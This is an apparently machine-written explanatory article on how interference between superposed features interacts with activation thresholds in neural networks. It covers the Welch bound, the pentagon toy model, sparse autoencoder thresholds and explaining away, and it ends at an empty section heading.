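# Interference between superposed features and the activation threshold in neural networks

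## Features, overlapping directions and thresholds

In an artificial neural network, interference is the part of a unit's input that comes from features other than the unit's own. Features are the properties of the input that the network represents, and interference appears when a network represents more of them than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Many units output nothing until their summed input passes a threshold. Interference adds to that sum or subtracts from it, so it can switch a unit on when its feature is absent or keep it off when the feature is present. The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, defines as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. That translation requires knowing which units will be on.

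### Neurons, activations and features

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. This weighted sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then adds a constant, the bias b, and applies an activation function to produce its output, or activation. The standard example of an activation function is ReLU (the rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron therefore outputs zero unless its pre-activation exceeds its threshold, θ = −b. With a bias of −0.3, a pre-activation of 0.2 gives an output of 0, and a pre-activation of 0.5 gives an output of 0.2. The term "unit" covers anything that sums its inputs and applies a threshold in this way, including neurons and the outputs of small experimental models.

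The m activations of a layer form an m-dimensional vector h, called the hidden vector. Researchers usually describe its contents in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Feature i has a value f_i, which is zero when the property is absent.

There is no fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this would include "cat plus car" as readily as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network might detect before any human understands it. The third, which they tentatively adopt, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They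 concede that this definition is slightly circular. Calculating interference requires only a list of d features, each with a value on every input.

It also needs an assumption about how the values get into h. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction w_i in the m-dimensional space, and the hidden vector is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

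h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty were directions that one could add and remove. Only the step from features to h is linear, as Elhage and colleagues stress, and the values f_i may be very complicated functions of the input. In real networks the equation holds at best approximately. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of quantities that vary along curves and of concepts that take up several dimensions. Most of the theory nevertheless assumes the simple version, with one direction of length 1 per feature.

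### Signal and interference

A unit can read feature i out of h by using the coordinates of w_i as its weights. Its pre-activation is then the inner product w_i·h, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For two directions of length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. The inner product of two feature directions, w_i·w_j, is called their overlap.

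Take two features in a plane, with w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8), so that their overlap is 0.6. If f_1 = 2 and f_2 = 1, the hidden vector is (2.6, 0.8). A unit that reads along w_1 receives 2.6, though the value of its feature is 2. A unit that reads along w_2 receives 2.2, more than double the true value of 1. Substituting the sum for h into w_i·h gives the general rule:

w_i·h = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) f_j

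The first term is the signal. Everything under the summation sign is interference, which some papers call cross-talk. Each other feature contributes its value multiplied by its overlap with w_i, and absent features contribute nothing. The unit becomes active when the total exceeds θ, so a total of 2.2 that includes 1.2 of interference has the same effect as a signal of 2.2 with no interference.

The terms "superposition" and "interference" come from physics. An appendix to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the first to the theory of linear systems, where the sum of two solutions is also a solution, and the second to the same principle applied to waves. Neither use involves quantum entanglement. The appendix also describes a closer parallel in signal processing, called aliasing, in which too few measurements make different signals look the same.

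Interference between features can help a network, although most of the literature treats it as a defect. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of text. The network gave related words overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". Whether the input from interference does harm depends on which features tend to occur together.

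### Superposition and its lookalike

A network is in superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions overlap, and their values can still be recovered. Elhage and colleagues define the term by the first condition alone. Prieto and colleagues state the other two exactly. Every feature must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder (a procedure that computes feature values from h) must reconstruct all but a small share of each feature's variance. Without the decoder condition, a set of overlapping directions could qualify even if no procedure could recover any feature values from it.

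Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension, with w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1, so that h = f_1 − f_2. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. One unit outputs ReLU(h) and the other ReLU(−h). When only the first feature is present, the first unit receives 1 and outputs 1, while the second receives −1 and outputs 0, so both are correct. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because then h = 0 and both units output 0. With p = 0.01 that happens once in ten thousand inputs, and the two units account for about 99% of each feature's variance. A decoder without a threshold, which can only multiply h by a number and add a constant, accounts for at most half of that variance, however rare the features are.

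Networks often contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Polysemanticity is easy to confuse with superposition, but it can occur even when there are enough neurons for every feature, although *Unboxing the Black Box* describes a polysemantic neuron as one that encodes multiple features because the model has a limited number of neurons. If two features lie exactly along the axes of two neurons and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the first neuron's value becomes 0.71 f_1 − 0.71 f_2 and the second's becomes 0.71 f_1 + 0.71 f_2. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the overlap of the two directions is still zero, so a unit in the next layer that reads along w_1 receives only f_1. Rotating back restores the original arrangement without loss.

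Polysemantic neurons show that features do not line up with individual neurons, but not that features outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe results in which random starting weights lead several features to share a neuron even though the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Evidence for superposition has to come from the overlaps between feature directions and from a count of the features that a decoder can recover.

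### Why the overlaps cannot all be zero

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. Once d exceeds m, at least one pair must overlap. How much is a question that communications engineers met first. In 1974 L. R. Welch, who was interested in signals for channels that many transmissions share, proved a lower limit on the largest overlap within any set of unit-length vectors. For d vectors in m dimensions, with d greater than m, the Welch bound is

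largest |w_i·w_j| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

*Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) gives a short geometric proof. The overlaps form a table with d rows and d columns, with w_i·w_j in row i and column j. Each direction has length 1, so the diagonal entries are all 1 and add up to d. The table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its own axes) also add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when m eigenvalues each equal d/m, so it is at least d²/m. Because the table is symmetric, this sum equals the sum of the squares of all its entries. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m for the squared overlaps between different directions. There are d(d − 1) of these, so their average is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). The largest squared overlap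 is at least the average, and taking the square root gives the bound.

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the expression under the root is 9,000 / (1,000 × 9,999), or about 0.0009, so some pair must overlap by at least 0.03. Adding features barely raises this minimum, which is 0.0316 for a million features in the same space. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that the bound approaches 1/√m when d is much larger than m, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions.

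The bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two directions, and the largest overlap in a network may be well above it. A set of directions reaches the bound only if all its overlaps have the same size, which is impossible for many combinations of d and m. Three directions in a plane reach it when they are 120 degrees apart, with every overlap at −0.5. For five directions in a plane, the formula gives 0.61, but the smallest achievable value is 0.81, because any five lines through a point in a plane include two within 36 degrees of each other.

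A single overlap of 0.03 is harmless, and the number of directions that fit with all overlaps below a fixed small tolerance grows exponentially with m. But the proof above limits the total as well as the worst case. In the example, the squared overlaps of a direction with all the others must add up to 9 on average. Elhage and colleagues use this sum to measure how much a feature shares its dimensions, and they point out that a value of 1 or more means some group of other features can drive the unit as strongly as its own feature. If every overlap had a size of 0.03, it would take 34 other features, each with value 1 and a positive overlap, to push a unit's pre-activation above 1 with its own feature absent. Whether that many are ever active together depends on sparsity, the condition that only a few features, k of the d, are active on any one input.

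Giving each unit weights other than w_i can reduce the interference but cannot remove it all. If every unit received only its own feature, the table of effective connections from features to units would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. That table has d independent rows, but a table whose connections all run through m dimensions has at most m. Shi and colleagues calculate the least possible squared error for uncorrelated features of equal variance, centred on zero. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the error is at least 90,000 times one feature's variance with the weights w_i, and at least 9,000 times with the best weights. The features' combined variance is 10,000 times that of one feature, so even the best weights lose at least nine tenths of it. These figures apply to units that only add up their weighted inputs. Units with thresholds can do better on suitable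 inputs, as the example of two features in one dimension showed.

### Working out the active units by reasoning

Suppose someone knows every feature direction, every threshold, and the value of each feature present in an input. This information fully determines the activation pattern, meaning which units are active and which are silent. Mental simulation means trying to work out this pattern by reasoning, without computing the forward pass, the network's full calculation.

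Lipton (2016) proposed a closely related idea in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is so limited that the disagreement can span only a few orders of magnitude. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses essentially this test, and applies it to models such as decision trees of limited depth. An essay, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, objects that working through a calculation is different from understanding what it will give. With enough paper and time, a person could in principle carry out a great many procedures by hand, but someone who had spent hours with a network's weight matrices would have no idea why it made its decisions once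 they could no longer consult the exact numbers.

With 50 of the 10,000 features active and one unit per feature, the signal-plus-interference formula requires about 500,000 products of an overlap and a value, and each overlap is itself a sum of 1,000 products. A computer can do this quickly, but it is then running the network or something equivalent. A person needs a shortcut, and the obvious one is to ignore the interference. Unit i is then active exactly when f_i exceeds the unit's threshold, so a person can predict which units are active by reading down the list of features present. Elhage and colleagues hope that features will let people "reason about the model without fitting the whole thing in our heads", which relies on something like this shortcut. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) also excludes the forward pass, but for a language model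 instead of a person. The language model receives a network's weights as text and cannot run the network, a task that the paper likens to reading a program.

The shortcut of ignoring interference gives the right activation pattern only if interference pushes no unit across its threshold in either direction. We still need to know which units interference switches on or off for a given set of features, whether a person can predict this from the weights and the list of features without computing the full sum, and what must be true of the inputs for it to be safe to ignore interference.

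## How interference decides which units fire

The interference needed to push a unit to the wrong side of its threshold depends on whether the unit's own feature is present. If I_i is the interference at unit i, the unit's pre-activation is f_i + I_i.

### The two firing conditions

When feature i is absent, the whole pre-activation is interference, so the unit stays silent only if

I_i ≤ θ

When feature i is present with value a, the unit fires only if

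a + I_i > θ, which is the same as I_i > −(a − θ)

A false firing occurs when a unit fires although its feature is absent, and a missed firing occurs when the unit does not fire although its feature is present. With θ = 0.35 and a = 1, positive interference of more than 0.35 causes a false firing, and negative interference of at least 0.65 causes a missed one. The two margins, θ and a − θ, add to a, so moving the threshold widens one and narrows the other by the same amount.

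The sign of the interference matters as much as its size. Negative interference is harmless to a unit that should be silent, because a ReLU outputs zero however far its pre-activation is below the threshold. But it can also silence a unit whose feature is present. Positive interference can switch on a unit that should be silent. If a unit is already correctly active, positive interference keeps it on but makes its output too large. Positive interference can also help a weak feature pass the threshold. A feature with value 0.3 cannot pass a threshold of 0.35 alone, but it can with 0.1 of positive interference. Elhage and colleagues call negative interference "free" when exactly one feature is active, because every unit that receives it should then be silent. When several features are active, they also interfere with one another.

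Interference can be bounded without knowing the signs of the overlaps. Shi and colleagues point out that if at most k features are active, none has a value larger than 1, and no overlap is larger in size than μ, then interference cannot exceed kμ. When kμ is smaller than both margins, every unit is on the correct side of its threshold. This bound is cautious because it assumes that every overlap has the largest size and the harmful sign.

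### Five directions in a plane

When Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five sparse features in two dimensions, the network arranged the feature directions as a regular pentagon. Directions 1 to 5 are spaced 72 degrees apart, starting with w_1 = (1, 0). Neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and directions two steps apart by cos 144° = −0.809. In this example, each direction has a unit with threshold θ = 0.35. The table shows every unit's pre-activation for four inputs.

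| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Units that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, value 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |
| 1 and 2, value 1 each | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 | 1, 2 |
| 2 and 5, value 1 each | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.191 | 1 |
| 1, value 2 | 2 | 0.618 | −1.618 | −1.618 | 0.618 | 1, 2, 5 |

When feature 1 alone is active, with value 1, the correct units fire. Its neighbours receive 0.309, just below the threshold, and the other two units receive negative interference, which cannot make them fire. The guarantee based on kμ does not cover even this input, because the largest overlap in absolute value is 0.809.

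Features 2 and 5 together give almost the worst possible result, because the only unit that fires belongs to an absent feature. Unit 1 receives 0.309 from each of them, and although neither input is enough alone, the total of 0.618 makes it fire. Unit 2 receives 1 from its own feature and −0.809 from feature 5, which leaves 0.191, too little for it to fire. Unit 5 also receives a total of 0.191, so both present features go undetected.

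Which units fire also depends on the features' values. If feature 5 drops to 0.5 while feature 2 stays at 1, unit 2 rises to 0.595 and fires. Unit 5 falls to −0.309, and unit 1 still fires falsely at 0.464. By symmetry, all five pairs of neighbouring features behave like features 1 and 2, and all five non-neighbouring pairs behave like features 2 and 5.

No common threshold gives the right result for features 2 and 5. Unit 1 receives a larger input than units 2 and 5, which should fire, so any threshold low enough for them to fire also makes unit 1 fire. Separate thresholds do not help if the units must handle every pair of features, because each unit would have to stay off at 0.618, when both neighbouring features are present, yet fire at 0.191, when its own feature appears with one that is two steps away.

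Features 2 and 5 together look so much like feature 1 because their vectors sum to a multiple of w_1. Adding w_2 = (0.309, 0.951) to w_5 = (0.309, −0.951) cancels the second coordinate and leaves (0.618, 0), which is 0.618 w_1. Feature 1 alone at value 0.618 produces exactly the same hidden vector h, so no later layer or readout that computes from h can distinguish the two inputs.

This collision can happen only if feature 1 can take the value 0.618. If every feature is either 0 or 1, the 32 possible inputs produce 31 different hidden vectors, because only the empty input and the input with all five features coincide. A decoder restricted to values of 0 and 1 could then identify features 2 and 5 from (0.618, 0), but the thresholded units would still produce the wrong activation pattern. So a wrong pattern does not prove that h has lost the information, because the units may be unable to extract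 it.

### Three directions that cancel

With three directions at 120 degrees, the information can be lost even when features are all-or-nothing. Every overlap is −0.5, so if no feature value is negative, an absent feature's unit never receives positive interference and cannot fire falsely. Shi and colleagues show that, with θ = 0, a single active feature of any value is recovered exactly, because its own unit receives the full value and the ReLU removes the negative amounts that the other two receive.

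When only two features are present, each at value 1, each of their units receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the right units fire but at half strength. When all three are present at value 1, each unit receives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and none fires. The three directions add up to the zero vector, so this input has the same h as the empty input. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can distinguish the two, and that raising the three values together makes the error arbitrarily large. Adding the same amount to all three values never changes h, so values of 2, 1 and 1 give the same h as feature 1 alone at value 1.

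These directions reach the Welch bound, but keeping every overlap as small as possible does not stop several directions from cancelling.

### Where to put the threshold

In the pentagon, any θ from 0.309 up to (but not including) 1 gives the right pattern for a single feature at value 1. If feature 1 has value 2, however, it sends 0.618 to each neighbour, and both fire falsely at θ = 0.35, as the last row of the table shows. Raising θ to 0.65 would prevent this, but a feature present alone with any value up to 0.65 would then go undetected. A ReLU also subtracts the threshold from any input that exceeds it, so a feature with value 1 would produce an output of 0.35 instead of 0.65. Shi and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in terms of a negative bias, which removes small positive interference but also shrinks the true signals.

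Much of the work on this trade-off concerns sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Each direction has a unit with a threshold. An appendix to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a unit whose feature is present half the time. When the feature is absent, the unit's weighted input follows a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, which represents interference from overlapping features. When the feature is present, the input follows a bell curve centred on 2 with standard deviation 0.5. These two curves determine the error rates and average outputs for any threshold.

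| θ | False firings when absent | Missed firings when present | Average ReLU output when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | under 0.01% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 16% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 0.20 |

A ReLU's threshold θ determines both whether the unit fires and how strong its output is, because the output is the amount by which the input exceeds θ (see the appendix). Multiplying the output by a constant does not recover the original value for every input. With θ = 1, doubling the output restores an input of 2, but turns an input of 3 into 4 and an input of 1.5 into 1.

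*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) separates the two jobs with an activation function called JumpReLU, which outputs zero below the threshold and passes the pre-activation on unchanged above it. Training sets a different threshold for each unit, as it still does in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). JumpReLU removes the shrinkage, but a unit with a given θ fires on the same inputs as before, so the columns of false and missed firings in the table do not change. It also passes on interference at full strength. When features 2 and 5 of the pentagon appear together, unit 1 outputs 0.268 with a ReLU and 0.618 with a JumpReLU.

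### Neurons that serve no single feature

The units so far each have a feature to read. A hidden neuron in a trained network often has no such feature, and its weights form a vector v that need not match any feature direction. Its pre-activation is

v·h = (v·w_1) f_1 + (v·w_2) f_2 + … + (v·w_d) f_d

and it fires when this total exceeds θ. Each feature pushes the neuron up or down by its value times v·w_j. No term is the signal until someone specifies what the neuron is for.

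In the pentagon, a neuron whose weight vector has length 1 and points halfway between w_1 and w_2 has a dot product of 0.809 with the directions of features 1 and 2, −0.309 with those of features 3 and 5, and −1 with that of feature 4. With θ = 0.35, the only single features that make it fire are 1 and 2, so it acts as a detector of "1 or 2". The contributions of features 1 and 2 are then the signal, and those of the other features are interference. If features 1 and 4 appear together, the total is −0.191, so the neuron does not fire even though feature 1 is present.

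With θ = 1.2, the same weights detect "1 and 2", since the two features together give 1.618 while each alone gives 0.809. Feature 4 can stop this detector from firing too, by reducing the total to 0.618. The detector can now fire falsely without interference, because feature 1 alone at value 1.5 gives 1.21. If nobody knows what a neuron is meant to detect, its firings can't be called true or false, but whether it fires still depends on whether the total exceeds θ.

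A neuron can still make errors when v is chosen freely. Suppose we want it to fire exactly when feature 1 is present. The empty input gives h = 0, features 1 and 3 at value 1 give w_1 + w_3 = 0.618 w_2, and feature 2 alone at value 1 gives w_2. These three vectors lie on a straight line, with the one from the input containing feature 1 in the middle. A weighted sum changes at a constant rate along a line, so it cannot be above θ in the middle and at or below θ at both ends. Every choice of weights and threshold therefore gets at least one of the three inputs wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a straight boundary between two sets of feature values can become curved when the features share fewer dimensions, in which case a detector that draws straight boundaries fails.

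### Explaining away

In a thresholded readout with fixed weights, all input along w_i counts as evidence for feature i, even when another feature already accounts for it. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) illustrate the alternative, called explaining away, with a lawn that could be wet from either rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof is evidence of rain, and once rain accounts for the wet lawn, the sprinkler becomes less likely, although the lawn is as wet as before.

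The Locally Competitive Algorithm applies the idea to overlapping directions. As *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* (2012) describes it, all outputs start at zero, each unit receives its usual input w_i·h, and active units then inhibit one another in proportion to their overlap and their output. If s_j is the output of unit j, the quantity that unit i compares with its threshold settles at

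u_i = w_i·h − Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) s_j

Substituting the signal-plus-interference formula for w_i·h gives

u_i = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j)(f_j − s_j)

Feature j now disturbs unit i only to the extent that unit j's output differs from f_j.

This corrects the false firings in the last row of the pentagon table, where feature 1 has value 2. Unit 1 outputs 2 − 0.35 = 1.65. It subtracts 0.309 × 1.65 = 0.51 from units 2 and 5, which drop from 0.618 to 0.108 and stop firing.

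The same subtraction can restore a missed feature when the overlaps are negative. In the arrangement with three directions at 120 degrees and θ = 0, let the feature values be 1, 0.5 and 0. The fixed readout gives 0.75, 0 and −0.75, so it misses feature 2. With interaction, unit 1's output of 0.75 adds 0.375 to unit 2's input, so unit 2 fires and raises unit 1 to 0.94. The outputs settle at the true values of 1, 0.5 and 0. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the same structure, a weighted sum with a ReLU plus inhibition between units, from the conditions for an optimal sparse code. A fixed readout lacks the inhibition, which is unnecessary when the directions are orthogonal.

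Explaining away cannot recover information missing from h. Given the hidden vector for features 2 and 5 of the pentagon, the algorithm activates only unit 1, because feature 1 is a simpler explanation of the same vector. *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities* (2019), which models the visual cortex, describes such competition as suppressing weakly active neurons in favour of strongly active ones, but in the pentagon example the most strongly active unit is the wrong one.

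Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a condition that rules out such collisions. If at most k features are active, each h has only one explanation provided that no set of 2k or fewer directions can be scaled, with at least one nonzero scale, and added to give zero. This is because two explanations of the same h would differ in at most 2k features, and the difference would add up to zero. Any three directions in a plane can cancel like this, so the pentagon meets the condition only when at most one feature is active at a time. For features 2 and 5, the cancelling combination is w_2 + w_5 − 0.618 w_1. The example with values 1, 0.5 and 0 avoids a collision because the values cannot be negative and at least one feature is absent.

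Even where the explanation is unique, a single layer of fixed readouts cannot always find it. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this for cases with more features than dimensions and two or more features active at once. The readouts are limited, as units without thresholds are, because all d pre-activations come from the same m numbers. Vafaii and colleagues prove a related result for features that are present or absent at random, with noise added to h. If a feature's direction overlaps another without being parallel to it, no function of one fixed weighted sum, including a ReLU or JumpReLU unit, can give the exact probability of the feature's presence for every input.

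This proof does not cover TopK units, where only the K largest pre-activations fire, because each unit's state then depends on all the others. TopK still fails for features 2 and 5 of the pentagon because unit 1 ranks first. These proofs also don't show how often a readout will fail. A unit can give the wrong value or probability for a feature and still be on the right side of its threshold.

In synthetic tests by Vafaii and colleagues, removing the interactions between units made a sparse coding model worse at learning the true feature directions, especially when those directions overlapped more. Keeping only the excitatory interactions activated nearly every unit in the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the quality of the directions matters more than the inference step. Solving for the active features separately on each input recovered them almost perfectly when the true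 directions were given, but fell short of this with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder.

Someone who knows every true direction could therefore often use explaining away to work out from h which features are present. Predicting which units fire is a different task. Units in an ordinary feedforward layer receive no input from the other units in their layer, so they make the errors in the pentagon table, and a correct prediction of the activation pattern has to include those errors.

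## How networks keep interference below the threshold

The units of an ordinary feedforward layer cannot inhibit one another, so a network has to limit interference using weights and biases that stay the same for every input. Small trained networks do this mainly by arranging the feature directions so that most interference is negative, and by setting thresholds above much of the positive interference. Researchers have also hand-built networks that average out interference over many neurons or round it off between layers, which shows that these methods are possible but not that training produces them.

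### Directions and biases in trained toy models

In the experiments that produced the pentagon, Elhage and colleagues trained the network on lists of d feature values. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, usually independently of the others. The network multiplied each feature's direction by its value and added the results to get h. Each feature had a ReLU unit that took the dot product of h with the same direction and added a bias. Training reduced the squared difference between the units' outputs and the original values, giving more weight to features marked as important.

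With 20 features, five dimensions and no ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the others. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was active on every input. As the features became sparser, the ReLU network stored more than five, and the less important ones were the first to share dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues explain the change by sorting inputs according to how many features are active. When features are very rare, nearly every input has one active feature or none. Empty inputs cause no error unless a bias is positive, so the arrangement of directions depends mainly on inputs with one active feature. Suppose that feature i is active alone, that all directions have length 1 and that all biases are zero. Unit i receives f_i and outputs it exactly. Every other unit j receives (w_i·w_j) f_i and should output zero, so the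 total squared error is

f_i² Σ_{j≠i} max(0, w_i·w_j)²

The ReLU removes negative overlaps from the sum, where they would otherwise count as much as positive ones. If the network drops feature i, the average error is the average of f_i², which is 1/3 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Storing another feature therefore reduces the total error if the positive overlaps it creates add less error than storing it removes.

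Two features with opposite directions, like the earlier pair in one dimension, cause no error on these inputs. A space of m dimensions has room for m such pairs, or 2m features. With more than 2m directions, some must overlap positively. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the stored features formed opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity.

Five features in a plane exceed the limit of four. The network could store two opposite pairs and drop the fifth feature, which gives a total error of 1/3 when summed over the five cases where a single feature is active. In a pentagon with zero biases, each active feature sends 0.309 of its value to each of its two neighbours. The resulting error is 2 × 0.309² / 3 = 0.064 per feature, or 0.32 over all five, which is almost the same as the error from dropping one feature.

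A negative bias greatly reduces the pentagon's error. If every unit has a bias of −0.2, and the directions are slightly longer so that a feature at value 1 still gives an output of 1, the error per feature falls from 0.064 to 0.018. About half of the remaining error comes from neighbours that still fire, and the other half from distortion of the active feature's own value. A bias of −0.3 almost stops the neighbours from firing, but the extra distortion raises the total error to 0.019. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained had both a slight negative bias and longer directions. When they made one of the five features much rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

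The calculation leaves out inputs with several active features, on which the pentagon can activate entirely wrong units. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, about one in ten non-empty inputs has two or more active features. Larger toy networks limited this problem by dividing their features into small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Each group is at right angles to the others, so features interfere only within their own group, however many features the network stores. At 5% activity, when one feature is active, the chance that another in its group is also active is 5% for an opposite pair and 19% for a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

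### A neuron that cancels another neuron's output

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute with superposed features by outputting the absolute value of each one. Feature values now ranged from −1 to 1. The straightforward solution uses two neurons per feature, because |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). A network with six neurons for three features learned this solution. With 100 features and only 40 neurons, many neurons were each used for several features once the features were sparse enough.

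In one such network, a few neurons served two features with very unequal weights. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a neuron that computes N = ReLU(2f_1 − ½f_2) and adds ½N to the first output and 2N to the second. The neuron handles positive values of the first feature and negative values of the second.

If f_2 = −1 and the first feature is absent, N is 0.5. The second output receives the correct value of 1, and the first receives 0.25 of interference. If f_1 = 1 and the second feature is absent, N is 2. The first output receives the correct value of 1, but the second receives 4 instead of 0. With equal weights of 1 and −1, each feature would add 1 of interference to the other's output, so the unequal weights reduce interference in the first output and increase it in the second.

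The network used another neuron to remove this interference. Suppose this neuron outputs f_1 when the first feature is positive, and the second output subtracts four times that amount. The unwanted 4 then falls to 0. A larger subtraction would also work here, because the output's ReLU would turn the negative total into zero.

The cancellation can keep an output from firing when both features are present. If both values are 1, N is 1.5 and adds 3 to the second output, and the inhibiting neuron subtracts 4. A separate neuron for positive values of the second feature adds 1, so the total is 0 instead of the correct 1. Like the pentagon, this arrangement works well when only one feature is active and less well when features are active together.

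### Computing every AND with few neurons

Training tends to find solutions that are hard to analyse, so other researchers have designed networks whose errors they can bound. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers features that are either 0 or 1 and a layer that computes the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(f_1 + f_2 − 1), but 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, so this method would need about 50 million neurons.

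The construction connects each neuron to a random selection of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for each connection and a bias of −1. A neuron outputs 0 if at most one of its connected inputs is active, 1 if two are active and 2 if three are. To read the AND of features i and j, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose a layer has 40,000 neurons, each connected to each of the 10,000 inputs with probability 0.05. A pair of inputs then shares about 40,000 × 0.05² = 100 neurons. The table shows the average reading for a pair when three features are active in total.

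| Features of the pair that are present | Correct AND | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.05 |
| One | 0 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.007 |

When just one feature of the pair is present, a shared neuron fires only if it is also connected to one of the other two active features. These false firings affect about ten of the 100 neurons, so they add only about 0.1 to the average. This is well below a threshold of 0.5, so averaging can distinguish this case from the one where both features are present, even though some neurons misfire for almost every pair.

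Hänni and colleagues prove a stronger result than this example requires. In their construction, every pair's reading is within ε of the correct value on every input with at most k active features. For a fixed k, the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to log⁸ d / ε², which is far slower than the growth in the number of pairs when d is large.

The guarantee is of little use at realistic sizes. For a million features, log₂⁸ d is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. If ε is 0.1 and the unspecified constant in the bound is 1, the layer needs 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as if each pair had its own neuron. The example with 40,000 neurons looks much better because it concerns average readings, while the theorem must hold for every pair and every input.

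### When the inputs are also in superposition

In the table, every input had its own dimension. If the 10,000 features instead share a 1,000-dimensional vector h, a neuron can only add up the readings w_i·h of the features it is connected to, and every reading contains interference.

Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, with either sign. A neuron connected to 500 features picks up 500 such overlaps from each active feature. These mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about √500 × 0.03, or 0.7. With three features active, the typical total is about 1.2, above the threshold of 1. About a fifth of the neurons would then fire on interference alone, whereas fewer than 1% of neurons fire with separate inputs.

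A wider layer reduces interference because the overlaps are smaller and each neuron can have fewer connections. If the hidden vector and the layer both have width m, and the probability of a connection is about 1/√m, the interference at a neuron is typically about √(kd) / m^(3/4). To keep this small, m must be larger than about (kd)^(2/3).

This rough estimate agrees with the abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper, which gives a width of d^(2/3) when the inputs are in superposition. Their theorem for a single layer gives a smaller width, √d / ε². Both widths leave out logarithmic factors, which can be very large. For a million features, d^(2/3) is 10,000 and √d is 1,000.

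Hänni and colleagues also show that a layer with random weights and no biases already contains the ANDs. To read the AND of features i and j, one adds the outputs of neurons on which the two features have weights of the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. If either feature is absent, the two groups cancel on average. If both are present, the two features push each neuron in the first group in the same direction, up or down, so pre-activations vary more widely across that group. The ReLU keeps only the positive side of this variation, so the first group has the larger average output.

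Researchers may therefore be able to read a combination of features from a layer even if no later part of the network uses it. For this reason, Hänni and colleagues warn against treating a successful readout as strong evidence that a network uses the feature.

### Errors over many layers

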